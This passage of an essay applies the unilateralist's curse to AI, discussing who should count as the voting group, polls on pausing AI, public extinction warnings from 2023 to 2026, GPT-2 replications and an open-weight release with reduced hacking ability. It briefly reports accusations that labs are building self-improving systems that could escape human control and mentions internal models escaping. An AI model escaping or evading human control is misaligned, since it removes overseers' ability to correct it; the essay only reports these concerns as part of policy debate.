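The same difficulty could become common in AI. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, out of public view. A public vote on such a system would also have to be hypothetical, and employees of the organisation that built the system would be best placed to imagine that vote.

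The two versions of the paper use Ellsberg's case to discuss different objections. In the 2013 version, it appears under the heading "Empowering powerful groups", where the worry is that the principle of conformity would help groups that are already powerful to coordinate. One example is a cartel of mafia bosses. Any boss can destroy the cartel by withdrawing, so society may be better off if the bosses find it hard to act together. Ellsberg's colleagues were also a powerful group. According to the 2013 version, the people who might have valued the leak most, such as the American public and opponents of the war around the world, could not have carried it out.

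The 2016 version drops the mafia bosses and moves Ellsberg to a discussion of whether unilateral action has done more good than harm in the past. It still suggests, in a brief aside, that a broader group might have permitted the leak, supposing that many outsiders would have voted for it. The case is then mainly about whether mavericks tend to be right. That is a reasonable question, but the earlier discussion is more useful for choosing a voting group. It explains that the people able to act may be a biased electorate, because those who can reveal an institution's secrets are usually people the institution has chosen to trust.

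### Voting on who votes

People who disagree about who should have a vote cannot settle the matter with another vote, because the same disagreement would come up over who could take part in it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers had almost totally neglected the problem of deciding who belongs to the group. He also quotes Frederick Whelan, who argued in 1983 that democracy "cannot be brought to bear on the logically prior matter" of forming the group. Whelan concluded that democracy has limits and that its supporters should claim less for it.

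Arrhenius gives the example of a referendum on Northern Ireland's future, which could include voters from Northern Ireland, the whole United Kingdom, or the Irish Republic as well. A unionist and a nationalist might both be committed democrats and still disagree about who should vote, because the choice of voters could change the result. AI safety organisations would face the same difficulty if they voted on whether to give all AI researchers a say in what the field publishes. If they voted no, researchers outside those organisations could fairly object that they had no part in the decision.

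Arrhenius thinks Whelan's conclusion goes too far because it overlooks the difference between an ideal and a method of making decisions. Someone who uses voting as a method has some further aim, such as increasing people's wellbeing or protecting their liberty, and can choose, without an earlier vote, the voters who would best serve that aim.

In unilateralist's-curse reasoning, voting is meant to stop harmful actions without stopping good ones, so the best voting group is the one whose verdicts are most likely to be correct. That could be a fairly small panel of independent, well-informed people, including some who could never take the action themselves. This answer is attractive if accuracy is all that matters, but less satisfying to someone who thinks people have a right to take part in decisions that could kill them.

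### People whom the decision affects

Dahl thought everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. Arrhenius defends a version of this all-affected principle as part of a democratic ideal. For example, Icelanders have no claim to a say in what schools in Waco, Texas, teach, but they do have a claim to a say in which hairspray the teachers use if it damages the ozone layer.

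He also shows what can go wrong when a community takes its own boundaries for granted. Suppose the US government wants to test a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere. It can do so in Nevada, where the fallout will harm Americans, or near the border, where the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico. If only Americans vote, they will probably choose the border.

Whelan and Dahl both raised the usual objection to the all-affected principle, that it would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius replies that the principle is an ideal for judging institutions, which only have to come reasonably close to it.

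Goodin's more radical proposal in *Democratically Binding* (2011) is to give a vote to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. This avoids a circularity, because nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until the group has made it, and the outcome may depend on who votes. For almost any question, the proposal would include nearly everyone in the world, so the electorate would no longer change from one decision to the next.

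Goodin argues that including people with no stake in a decision does no harm, since they will vote at random and so won't change the outcome. But random votes cancel out only on average. If 100 affected people favour a proposal by 60 to 40, and 10,000 unaffected people vote by tossing a coin, the proposal will lose about 42% of the time. The problem would be smaller if people with no stake didn't vote, as many probably wouldn't.

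Even a worldwide vote would leave out future generations, who may have more at stake in decisions about advanced AI than anyone alive. Goodin considers appointing guardians to represent them, as courts do for children and for adults who cannot manage their own affairs. Guardians work best when they are close enough to the people they represent to know what those people would want and to care about it. Such closeness is plausible for the next generation or two, whose parents and grandparents are alive now, but much less so for people who will live centuries from now.

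### People subject to the decision

The all-subjected principle gives a vote to everyone who must obey a decision. It produces a smaller electorate that is usually easier to identify, and it fits the idea that a free people makes its own laws. The philosopher Vuko Andrić defends it in *The Boundary Problem*, a collection of papers.

The main weakness of giving a vote only to people who must obey a rule is that others can suffer from it too. Arrhenius's example is a group of nuclear power plants on the south coast of Sweden, just across the water from Copenhagen. Danes are not subject to Swedish law on maintaining the plants, so they would get no vote, although an accident could be a disaster for them.

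Under this principle, who gets to vote on an AI restriction depends on its legal form. If five developers agree to a voluntary pause, it binds only them, so only they would vote. If a national parliament bans the same work, the law applies to everyone in the country, including millions of people who could never break it, and they would all get a vote. The restriction and its effects might be nearly identical in both cases. People in other countries would have no vote in either case.

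The argument for excluding the fifth nation relies on a related idea, that those who refuse to be bound should not vote. The two ideas fit together well in a voluntary agreement, where those who vote can be exactly those who are bound. Neither idea protects the people affected by the members' decision.

A research field can reasonably set rules for its own journals and conferences, but this does not give it the right to decide for everyone else whether a dangerous technology should exist. Some insiders might answer that the field is a community with its own norms, so its members should naturally decide. A research field is not a state, but Goodin discusses a similar view of nations, on which democratic principles apply only once a community exists and do not determine who belongs to it. He rejects this view because it would mean that excluding women or the working class from the vote was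 not undemocratic.

### What the public and AI researchers want

Polls can be used to compare some of these voting groups. They measure only people's current views, which might change if they studied the question, but an agent who has to imagine a vote can use them instead of guessing.

In February 2026, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The technology site TechRadar reports a later YouGov poll for the *Economist* in which 71% said development was too quick.

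Someone can dislike the pace of AI and still oppose restrictions, so questions about specific policies are more informative. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults in July and August 2025. It found that 67% favoured a temporary pause, until stronger regulations were in place, on developing AI that could outperform humans at most tasks. Another 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. The question began by saying "some experts" had proposed the idea, which may have made it more appealing.

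The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a 2025 poll of 2,000 US adults in which 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, and only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for such limits, but its result is close to Verasight's.

Neither question mentioned the possible downsides of a pause. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) notes that pollsters have rarely measured the public's preferences against such tradeoffs. AIPI therefore paired most policy options with the strongest objection to them in its own June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Such a poll is a better guide to how people would vote after hearing both sides campaign.

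AI researchers seem less willing to stop. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, received survey answers from 475 AI researchers, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The questions covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that a minority wanted to halt AGI research until there was a way to fully control such systems. Most respondents either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one.

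However, 77% of respondents gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI, so they did not necessarily want to build AGI as soon as possible. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, which highlights this figure, also notes that 67% of respondents were academics and only 19% worked in companies, so the survey is weak evidence of how frontier developers would vote. Respondents could also skip topics. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body, according to AAAI (2025), so the results on AGI may come from far fewer than 475 people.

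One proposal that the Future of Life Institute put to the US public was to pause advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. The researchers considered a similar proposal, to halt AGI research until full control was possible. If the two count as the same proposal, the result depends on who votes. The US public would pass it with 64% in favour, while the researchers probably would not give it a majority. If everyone had one vote, the researchers would be far too few to affect the outcome.

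Some of this difference may come from the wording. Full control could be a harder condition to meet than proof of safety, and a researcher who thinks a halt is unenforceable might support one if governments could enforce it.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gives more detail on researchers' views about a narrower subject, AI systems with subjective experience, such as the capacity to feel pain. About 250 AI researchers rated each of several proposals on a scale where zero is neutral and negative numbers mean disagreement. On average they opposed a government ban (−0.91), were close to neutral on whether governments should pass regulation now (−0.09), and agreed that developers should introduce safeguards now (0.79). They had some concern about the risks, but they seem to have been more willing to ask developers to act than to ask governments to.

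Some measures might pass whichever group voted. Field and colleagues' 25 interviewees were split over regulatory "red lines" that AI developers would not be allowed to cross, but almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. Although the sample is small, the result suggests that the choice of voters matters most for proposals that would stop somebody from building something.

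Campaigners have sometimes asked for the approval of more than one group. In October 2025, prominent AI researchers and others signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the prohibition would remain until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and "strong public buy-in". Either scientists or the public could keep the prohibition in place, which protects the public from a decision by experts alone and everyone from a popular but dangerous project. However, a safe and valuable system could remain illegal because one group was too pessimistic, and the signatories would still have to agree on which scientists to count.

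American voters also disagree about who should decide. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten registered voters preferred careful AI development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. But *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports little agreement among the same voters about who should regulate it.

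## When an outsider's act is defection and when it is one voice among many

Few people can build a frontier AI system, but almost anyone can warn the public that AI may kill everyone, and they don't need a group's approval to do it. An explanation of the unilateralist's curse written for people in AI safety and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the example of somebody yelling from the mountain tops that AI is going to kill us all, which "pretty much anybody can do".

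The author then gives reasons why the effective altruism community was not giving such warnings. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many people came to AI safety through it.) The warnings made people think "we're weird", and they did not clearly help solve the technical problem of making AI safe. The author does not rule them out for ever, but adds that "everybody else has also thought of this idea" and has largely decided against it.

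The group has changed twice within a few sentences. "Anybody" means billions of people, but the reasons are those of a single movement. "Everybody else" must mean roughly that movement again, because most people had never considered giving such a warning and so had not decided against it.

One of the reasons also depends on who gives the warning. If it is a priest or a trade union leader, effective altruists will hardly look any weirder than before. The other reason applies to everyone, but it is a reason to spend one's time differently, not evidence that warnings do harm. The explanation itself mentions that people may leave a step to others because they are better at something else, so a mathematician may stay in the office without having judged that speeches are a bad idea.

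The advice to find out why others have held back is still sensible. People who had spent years on the subject had probably thought harder than most about how a warning could backfire. But they were a small part of the group able to give one, and their reasons for holding back were partly about themselves.

### One warning judged by four groups

The table below compares four groups that people might have in mind when they object to an outsider's public statement that AI may kill everyone. The entries on approval are guesses, because nobody seems to have asked any of these groups about exactly this.

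| Group | Who in it is able to warn | Would most approve? | Who is bound to stay silent | Position of the outsider who warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety insiders | Everyone | Probably not before 2023; more likely now | Those who have promised silence to an employer or to partners | In the minority before 2023, in company since |
| All AI researchers | Everyone | Divided, depending on the wording | Very few | On one side of an open dispute |
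| The public | Nearly everyone | Probably | Almost nobody | Probably with the majority |
| Governments | Everyone, and with unusual authority | Varies by country | Officials, and citizens where the law restricts such speech | Within their rights in most democracies |

The entry for researchers is based on Field's survey, in which academics and people in industry gave mixed answers. They might well approve of a warning that AI could kill everyone but object to a warning that it will.

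Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. People who believe this may not want an outsider to warn the public about it, but they would presumably be slow to forbid the warning. Governments have also begun to discuss AI safety. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reports that American and Chinese leaders talked about it in Beijing in 2026, but such talks do not decide who may warn the public.

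Changing who counts as the group changes whether the outsider is in a minority. It has much less effect on whether the outsider is a defector, because in every row few people are bound to stay silent, and an outsider is unlikely to be one of them.

### A vote and a chorus

Someone criticised for giving the warning may reply that they are only one voice among many. The phrase has two meanings, each of which supports a different defence.

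Being one voice among many can mean having one vote in a decision. The outsider's opinion then counts the same as anyone else's, and the outsider accepts the result. An outsider who loses the vote and speaks anyway cannot claim to be one voice among many in this sense.

"One voice among many" can also mean someone who is doing what many others already do, whether or not anyone has approved. The defence is that one more warning changes little, which could be true even if most people would prefer that all the warnings stop.

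Being one voice among many can mean speaking alongside others or casting one vote in a group decision, and the two are easy to confuse. A campaigner who speaks alongside others may sound as modest as a voter without having deferred to anyone. An insider who answers "you are only one voice" is usually thinking of a vote, and may be asking the campaigner to defer to the result of a vote that nobody has held.

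Petitions make the confusion worse because they look like votes but don't show how many people were asked to sign. A thousand signatures would be impressive if the organisers had asked 1,500 people, but if they had asked 100,000, 99% would not have signed. A long list of signatures is good evidence that many people share a view, but not that they would win a vote.

### How much warning is too much

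When many people have already given a warning, nobody who repeats it is decisive, so there is no point in judging the decision to repeat it as if everyone else had stayed silent. The total amount of warning matters instead, since it may be too small or too large.

The curse can return when each person's act adds to a shared total. Suppose the best number of public warnings is 20. With fewer, people ignore the danger, and with more, they get tired of hearing about it. Each person able to warn has an unbiased estimate of the best number, with a typical error of 10, and will add a warning while the total is below that estimate. If people can warn as often as they like, the person with the highest estimate will continue after everyone else has stopped. If each person can warn only once, and those with the highest estimates go first, the total stops growing once everyone who still thinks it too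 low has already warned.

| People able to warn | Total warnings if people can repeat them | Total warnings if each person warns at most once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 45 | about 26 |
| 1,000 | about 52 | about 38 |
| 10,000 | about 59 | about 46 |

All the totals are too high, and they rise with the number of people able to act. But limiting each person to one warning helps a great deal when that number is small, so an individual who signs a petition once is a much smaller worry than an organisation that can buy advertisements every week. The limit helps less if the most enthusiastic people do not go first, because people with moderate estimates give the early warnings and the enthusiasts then add theirs.

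Warnings differ in practice, though the model treats them as interchangeable. Someone who announces the year in which everyone will die, or who calls for violence against researchers, is taking a different step from someone who repeats a common warning. That person may well be the first to take it, so all the earlier reasons for caution apply again.

There can also be too few warnings. If everyone assumes that others have said enough, no one may speak up. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* adds that freedom to act alone can be good when the harm is small and easy to reverse, or when the actor bears the harm and everyone shares the benefits. A warning that leads to a week of ridicule fits this description fairly well, except that others in the field may share the embarrassment.

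### Warnings that work only together

A public warning from one person will probably change nothing, but it might if several hundred people join in. Such a warning falls between the steps that anyone can take alone and those that need everyone's consent, as does the movement in the digital minds essay that any two advocates could start.

Suppose a warning affects policy only if at least 150 people give it. The warning would do harm, but each person has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. In a field of 1,000 people, about 100 will speak, and the number will almost never reach 150. In a field of 1,500, it will reach 150 about half the time, and in a field of 2,000, almost every time.

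Requiring 150 people to take part therefore works like a vote in the smallest of these fields, where that is 15% of the members and only 10% are in favour. It gives no protection in the largest field. Almost anybody can warn the public about AI, so that field has millions of members, and it will be easy to find 150 who are making the same mistake. Shared errors weaken this safeguard even in a small field, because a single misleading argument could persuade hundreds of people at once.

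The advice to imagine that one's own choice is decisive can also fail when people must act jointly. Suppose that a warning works only if 150 of the field's 1,000 members speak, and that 90% of them would recognise a good warning as good. A member who imagines being decisive must assume that exactly 149 others speak and 850 stay silent. A good warning would have attracted about 900 people, so this member should conclude that the warning is a mistake and keep quiet. If everyone reasons this way, nobody speaks, even when the warning is good.

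According to a note in the essay, such reasoning may need qualification when actions matter only in combination and one person's choice is evidence about what others will choose. In these cases, it seems better to ask what would happen if everyone with similar evidence did the same. If they all follow their own judgement, about 900 people give a good warning and about 100 give a harmful one, so only the good warning is given by at least 150 people.

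### Public warnings from 2023 to 2026

Insiders soon spoke up. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but leaders from Meta did not. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four signatories from Anthropic's leadership.

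The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explained that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts shared those concerns. If experts had stayed quiet before then because they feared looking foolish, their silence was weak evidence that a warning would do harm, and anyone who counted every silent researcher as a vote against warning would have overestimated the opposition.

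Another explanation is that some of the signatories may have thought a warning in 2021 would have been premature, and that by 2023 people had seen enough of AI to take one seriously. In that case, their earlier silence was good evidence against issuing a warning in 2021. Both explanations are probably true of some people. Either way, the signatories acted together, so none of them had to be the lone optimist, although people who opposed the warning could not vote against it.

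The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence followed on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories went beyond a warning and demanded a prohibition. They included the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* page later showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

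According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), only six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI signed the statement. None of these companies' leaders signed, but the head of the Chinese developer z.AI did.

The organisers in turn accused the developers of acting alone. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." If humanity is the voting group, it was the companies that went ahead without permission, and the people warning about them are speaking for voters whom nobody consulted.

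In July 2026 employees of frontier companies published an open letter calling for control over the pace of AI development, which the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* mentions. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic (its chief executive among them), 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Only fifteen employees of those companies had signed the 2025 statement, but this comparison exaggerates the change, because controlling the pace is a milder demand than the prohibition that statement called for. Also, 267 people signed the employees' letter anonymously, which suggests that some insiders still expected to suffer for speaking out.

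The Center for AI Safety led another statement in November 2026, this time against a single company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build AI systems that improve themselves while warning that such systems could escape human control. It concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company". The statement appeared the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Fortune (2026) had reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over safety.

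The signatories disagree about a great deal. They include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who want AI development to stop, and Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also points to Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, a leading voice of a movement that wants AI to advance faster. Their thousand signatures therefore count as objections to one company's conduct and cannot also count as warnings that AI may kill everyone.

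By 2026, that warning was coming from inside the company. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. In the forum explanation, an outsider yelled while insiders stayed silent, but now outsiders were criticising what insiders did after giving the warning themselves.

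A developer can also claim to be one voice among many. If other companies would build the same systems anyway, the developer's choice is not decisive, and its effect depends on how much one more competitor speeds up the race. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, rejects this defence in Anthropic's case and accuses the company of driving the race. He and Anthropic disagree partly about what the other companies would do if Anthropic stopped. But a campaigner who defends issuing one more warning because many others already have cannot reject the same defence in principle for one more developer. The campaigner can only argue that an extra developer does far more harm.

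### What a charge of defection needs

Defection requires a decision, a person bound by it, and an act against it. The forum explanation describes none of these for the person on the mountain top. Many effective altruists had each decided not to give the warning, but similar choices made separately do not amount to a joint decision.

Suppose ten safety organisations agree in March to say nothing about a risk until they publish a joint report in June. An organisation that speaks in April defects, even if it turns out to be right. An eleventh organisation that nobody told about the agreement does not defect by speaking in April. An organisation that refused an invitation to join does not defect either, but it has less excuse, because it knows that ten others saw a reason to wait. An organisation that voted, lost and then spoke would normally be defecting, since voters usually let the others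 assume that they will accept the result.

People can also be bound by a job, a law, or a grant they accepted on clear conditions, but going to the same conferences and reading the same forum does not bind them.

A person who isn't bound can still be badly wrong, and a reckless warning may do more damage than a broken promise. Critics lose very little by giving up the word "defection", since they can still tell the outsider that the plan is probably a mistake and explain why, which is more useful. In the digital minds essay's example, ten organisations each have staff and outside reviewers look for flaws in their plans. This cuts each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3% and raises the chance that they all avoid a harmful step from about 35% to about 74%. The organisations have to ask for criticism and listen to it, but they don't have to obey anyone.

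Calling an act "defection" matters because people usually exclude defectors, stop funding them and warn others about them. These penalties can be fair if someone broke an agreement, but they are hard to justify against someone who never had the chance to make one.

### Whether an imagined vote can bind people

Those who call an outsider's act defection can reasonably reply that people can have obligations they never agreed to. The imagined vote that Bostrom and colleagues propose is meant for people who cannot communicate. If this norm is morally binding, it also binds an outsider whom nobody consulted.

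Whether the norm is binding depends on one's moral theory. Bostrom and colleagues explain that a rule consequentialist, who thinks the right rules are those whose general acceptance would have the best results, could treat it as a genuine moral principle. On many other theories, it would only be a guideline that helps people do good. Someone who ignores a guideline may have reasoned carelessly, but has not betrayed anyone.

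Even if the norm is binding, it does not help insiders much in this case. The imagined vote includes everyone able to take the step, which for a public warning means nearly every adult. Most of them are not safety insiders, and polls suggest they worry about the pace of AI. An outsider who applies the norm as Bostrom and colleagues wrote it would probably conclude that the warning is allowed. Insiders could argue that only competent people should vote, but they would then be proposing a different norm and would have to defend it.

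Following the norm also requires predicting whether most people would approve. Someone who honestly believes that they would, and speaks, has followed the norm even if the belief is false. Only someone who expected the majority to refuse and went ahead anyway would be defecting.

Another of their norms is to defer to existing laws and customs where doing so would lift the curse. In most democracies, the law lets anyone give the warning and anyone else contradict it. Armstrong observes that politics, academia and the courts are adversarial systems, which often get good results from participants who are biased or mistaken. This is a reason to worry less about an overconfident speech than about an overconfident laboratory, since opponents can answer a speech. That reason is weaker if a bad first impression would last for decades, or if a false alarm would make people ignore a true one.

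### Choosing the group to fit the verdict

This difficulty resembles the reference class problem in the philosophy of probability. An insurer estimating the chance that a 50-year-old woman will die within ten years can compare her with other women of 50, with smokers, or with mountaineers. She may belong to all three classes, and each gives a different answer. The outsider on the mountain top also belongs to several groups, and the chance that "most people" would approve depends on which group is counted.

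Some philosophers treat every probability as relative to some condition. On this view, the woman has one chance of dying given that she smokes and another given that she climbs, but no chance of dying independent of any condition. This removes the contradiction, but the insurer still has to decide what to charge her.

The same move removes part of the dispute over outsiders. Most safety insiders can oppose a warning while most of the public supports it, and neither fact makes the warning unilateral in an absolute sense. To decide whether to speak, the outsider still needs a reason to give one group's opinion more weight than another's.

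Without such a reason, either side can pick the group that gives the answer it wants. Suppose 60% of a large population oppose a warning. In a random group of 25 people, a majority will still favour it about 15% of the time. A campaigner who can choose among five such groups has a 57% chance of finding at least one that approves, and an 81% chance with ten groups. Real groups are even easier to exploit, because people with similar opinions tend to join the same ones.

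A campaigner who searches for a group that supports a warning repeats the mistake behind the unilateralist's curse, because they act on the most favourable of several verdicts. Critics can make the same mistake by searching for a group that opposes the warning. If 60% of the population support it, a critic with ten groups to choose from is as likely to find one that opposes it as a campaigner with the same choice is to find a supportive one when 60% oppose it.

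### Remedies

One remedy is to settle who is in the group before anyone knows what its members think. In the example with random groups, this lowers the campaigner's chance of finding approval from 57% back to 15%. A forum could, for instance, announce the members of a panel that will advise on every risky post for the next year. Because the members would be chosen before the posts were written, neither authors nor critics could tailor the panel to a particular case.

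Naming the group in advance works well for recurring decisions but poorly for a single warning about AI. Everyone in the field already has a fair idea of what safety researchers, accelerationists and the public think, so whoever names the group can usually foresee its verdict. A group chosen early can also be a bad one, such as a panel of people who all work for the same company.

It is better to choose the group according to the question being asked. To estimate how likely it is that somebody will give the warning, one should count everyone who could, not only effective altruists. To learn whether the warning would backfire, one should ask people who know how the public reacts to such warnings, including some insiders but also pollsters, journalists and people who have run campaigns about other dangers. To find out whether the speaker is a defector, one should look for an agreement or an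 obligation, regardless of what those people think of the warning.

Much of the disagreement disappears when people have to say what purpose the group serves. An insider who objects that "the community decided against this" would have to choose between claiming that its members know something and claiming that the outsider must obey them. The outsider can ask what the members know, but the claim to obedience needs an argument. Stating the group's purpose doesn't settle who should vote, however, because people want votes to be both accurate and fair, and those aims can require different voters.

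The remaining remedy is to ask whether the members of the proposed group would accept the outsider's vote in return. Safety researchers who want a campaigner to accept their majority decision about public warnings could be asked to give the campaigner a vote on some of their own decisions, such as whether to work for a frontier developer. If they refuse, they are asking the campaigner to defer to other people's votes when they will not do so themselves. Likewise, a campaigner who demands that the public decide about superintelligence ought to accept the public's verdict on their own campaign.

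Reciprocity is a fair test of whether people are entitled to complain of defection, but a poor way to find competent voters. A virologist can reasonably refuse to let a campaigner vote on laboratory procedure and still give the campaigner good advice. A small group might also refuse because it would lose almost all of its influence. If 200 researchers gave equal votes to all 71,390 signatories of the superintelligence statement, their own votes would be less than 0.3% of the total. The test also does not stop a clique from calling itself the community, because people who already agree will readily exchange votes.

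Bargaining over particular decisions may be more realistic than sharing votes on all of them. The digital minds essay describes one organisation that wants to start an AI rights movement and another that wants to lobby Congress. Each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own, and both would prefer patient technical work to having the two campaigns run at once, so they can agree to drop both campaigns. Safety insiders could similarly offer a campaigner, for example, early access to their evidence or a later joint announcement in exchange for a delay. The campaigner would be a defector only if they accepted the offer and then spoke early.

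## Actions that only a few can take

Almost anyone can warn the public about AI, but far fewer people can publish a powerful AI model, reveal a company's private test results, fund an AI laboratory on a large scale or cool the planet. Even when so few can act, it can still be hard to say who belongs to the group, because those who can act may easily misjudge how many others can too, and most of the people affected have no part in the decision.

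### GPT-2 and its replicas

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a much smaller version.

OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it themselves. It hoped that holding back would limit how many organisations could do so at first, and give the field time to discuss the implications. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

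OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. It published a medium-sized model in May, partly because it believed many others could already train something similar. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-sized model, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. The company concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". One difficulty was that it often didn't know whom to contact at other organisations.

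The restraint of those groups was probably evidence against publishing, but weaker evidence than if they had decided independently. If five groups had each judged the question independently and been right 75% of the time, their refusals would multiply the odds against publication by 243. But they all knew what OpenAI had decided, and some, such as the software company Hugging Face, had openly adopted a similar policy. A group that holds back only because OpenAI did so adds no evidence beyond OpenAI's own judgement.

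Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, was also nearly able to take the step. A Google research programme gave him free computing power, and he spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on the project. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to publish his full-sized replica on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's medium one.

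Leahy announced the plan on 6 June 2019 and dropped it on 13 June. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post that shares its title with his second announcement, quotes his reasons. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI researchers taught him a lot but didn't change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him in a later conversation. Leahy came to think that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2 itself. He reasoned that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers would need to be used to delaying a release when a colleague had safety concerns.

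Leahy consulted other people before acting and held back from publishing, though he still stood by most of what he had written. The post praises this as a way to avoid the unilateralist's curse. But he was not following a majority, since by his account many of the people who responded, perhaps most, fully supported publication. A vote among them might well have favored it.

The norm he adopted is closer to a veto, because a single colleague's concern is enough to delay a release. A delay is less of a loss than a refusal if it eventually ends, as OpenAI's did after nine months. But if each new objection could extend the delay, the most pessimistic colleague would decide whether the release happened.

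The replica was also much weaker than GPT-2. On one standard test of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better, it scored 43.8 and GPT-2 scored 18.7. In *Addendum*, Leahy judged it no more dangerous at generating text than the smallest version OpenAI had released. He still withheld it, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because publishing would have undermined his message.

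One commenter on the LessWrong post called the gesture purely symbolic and suspected that Leahy had changed his mind partly because important people took him seriously. Another thought he should have emailed OpenAI privately instead of issuing a public ultimatum. But Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if the plan had not been public. Leahy was an unknown student, and he gained access to people whose judgement was worth having by announcing his plan and leaving several weeks for objections.

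Two master's students at Brown University made the opposite choice and published their replication of the model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the two built it without any previous experience in language modelling, using computing time worth about $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's strategy could not work because so many others could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tool for countering text generated by such models.

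The first argument depends on what the others were going to do. Suppose six other groups would each publish at a random time, after a year on average. The first would publish after about two months, so publishing today would bring the release forward by only that much. If all six had instead decided against publishing, waiting would prevent the release, and their decisions would be evidence that releasing was a mistake. Knowing that six groups are able to publish does not show which case applies.

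The Brown release made at most about three months' difference, because OpenAI published the full model in November 2019. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Other developers had published larger models since August. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) notes that training a comparable model cost about $20 by 2024.

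### Open-weight models in 2026

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about two thousand times as many weights as GPT-2. The company promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November, and did so.

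Moonshot first removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the published model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's rival open model solved 85.7%.

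Moonshot was in effect asking whether anyone had already taken the same step. An open model better at hacking already existed, so publishing a slightly weaker one would presumably add little harm. Without the cuts, Moonshot would have been the first to publish a model scoring above 90%.

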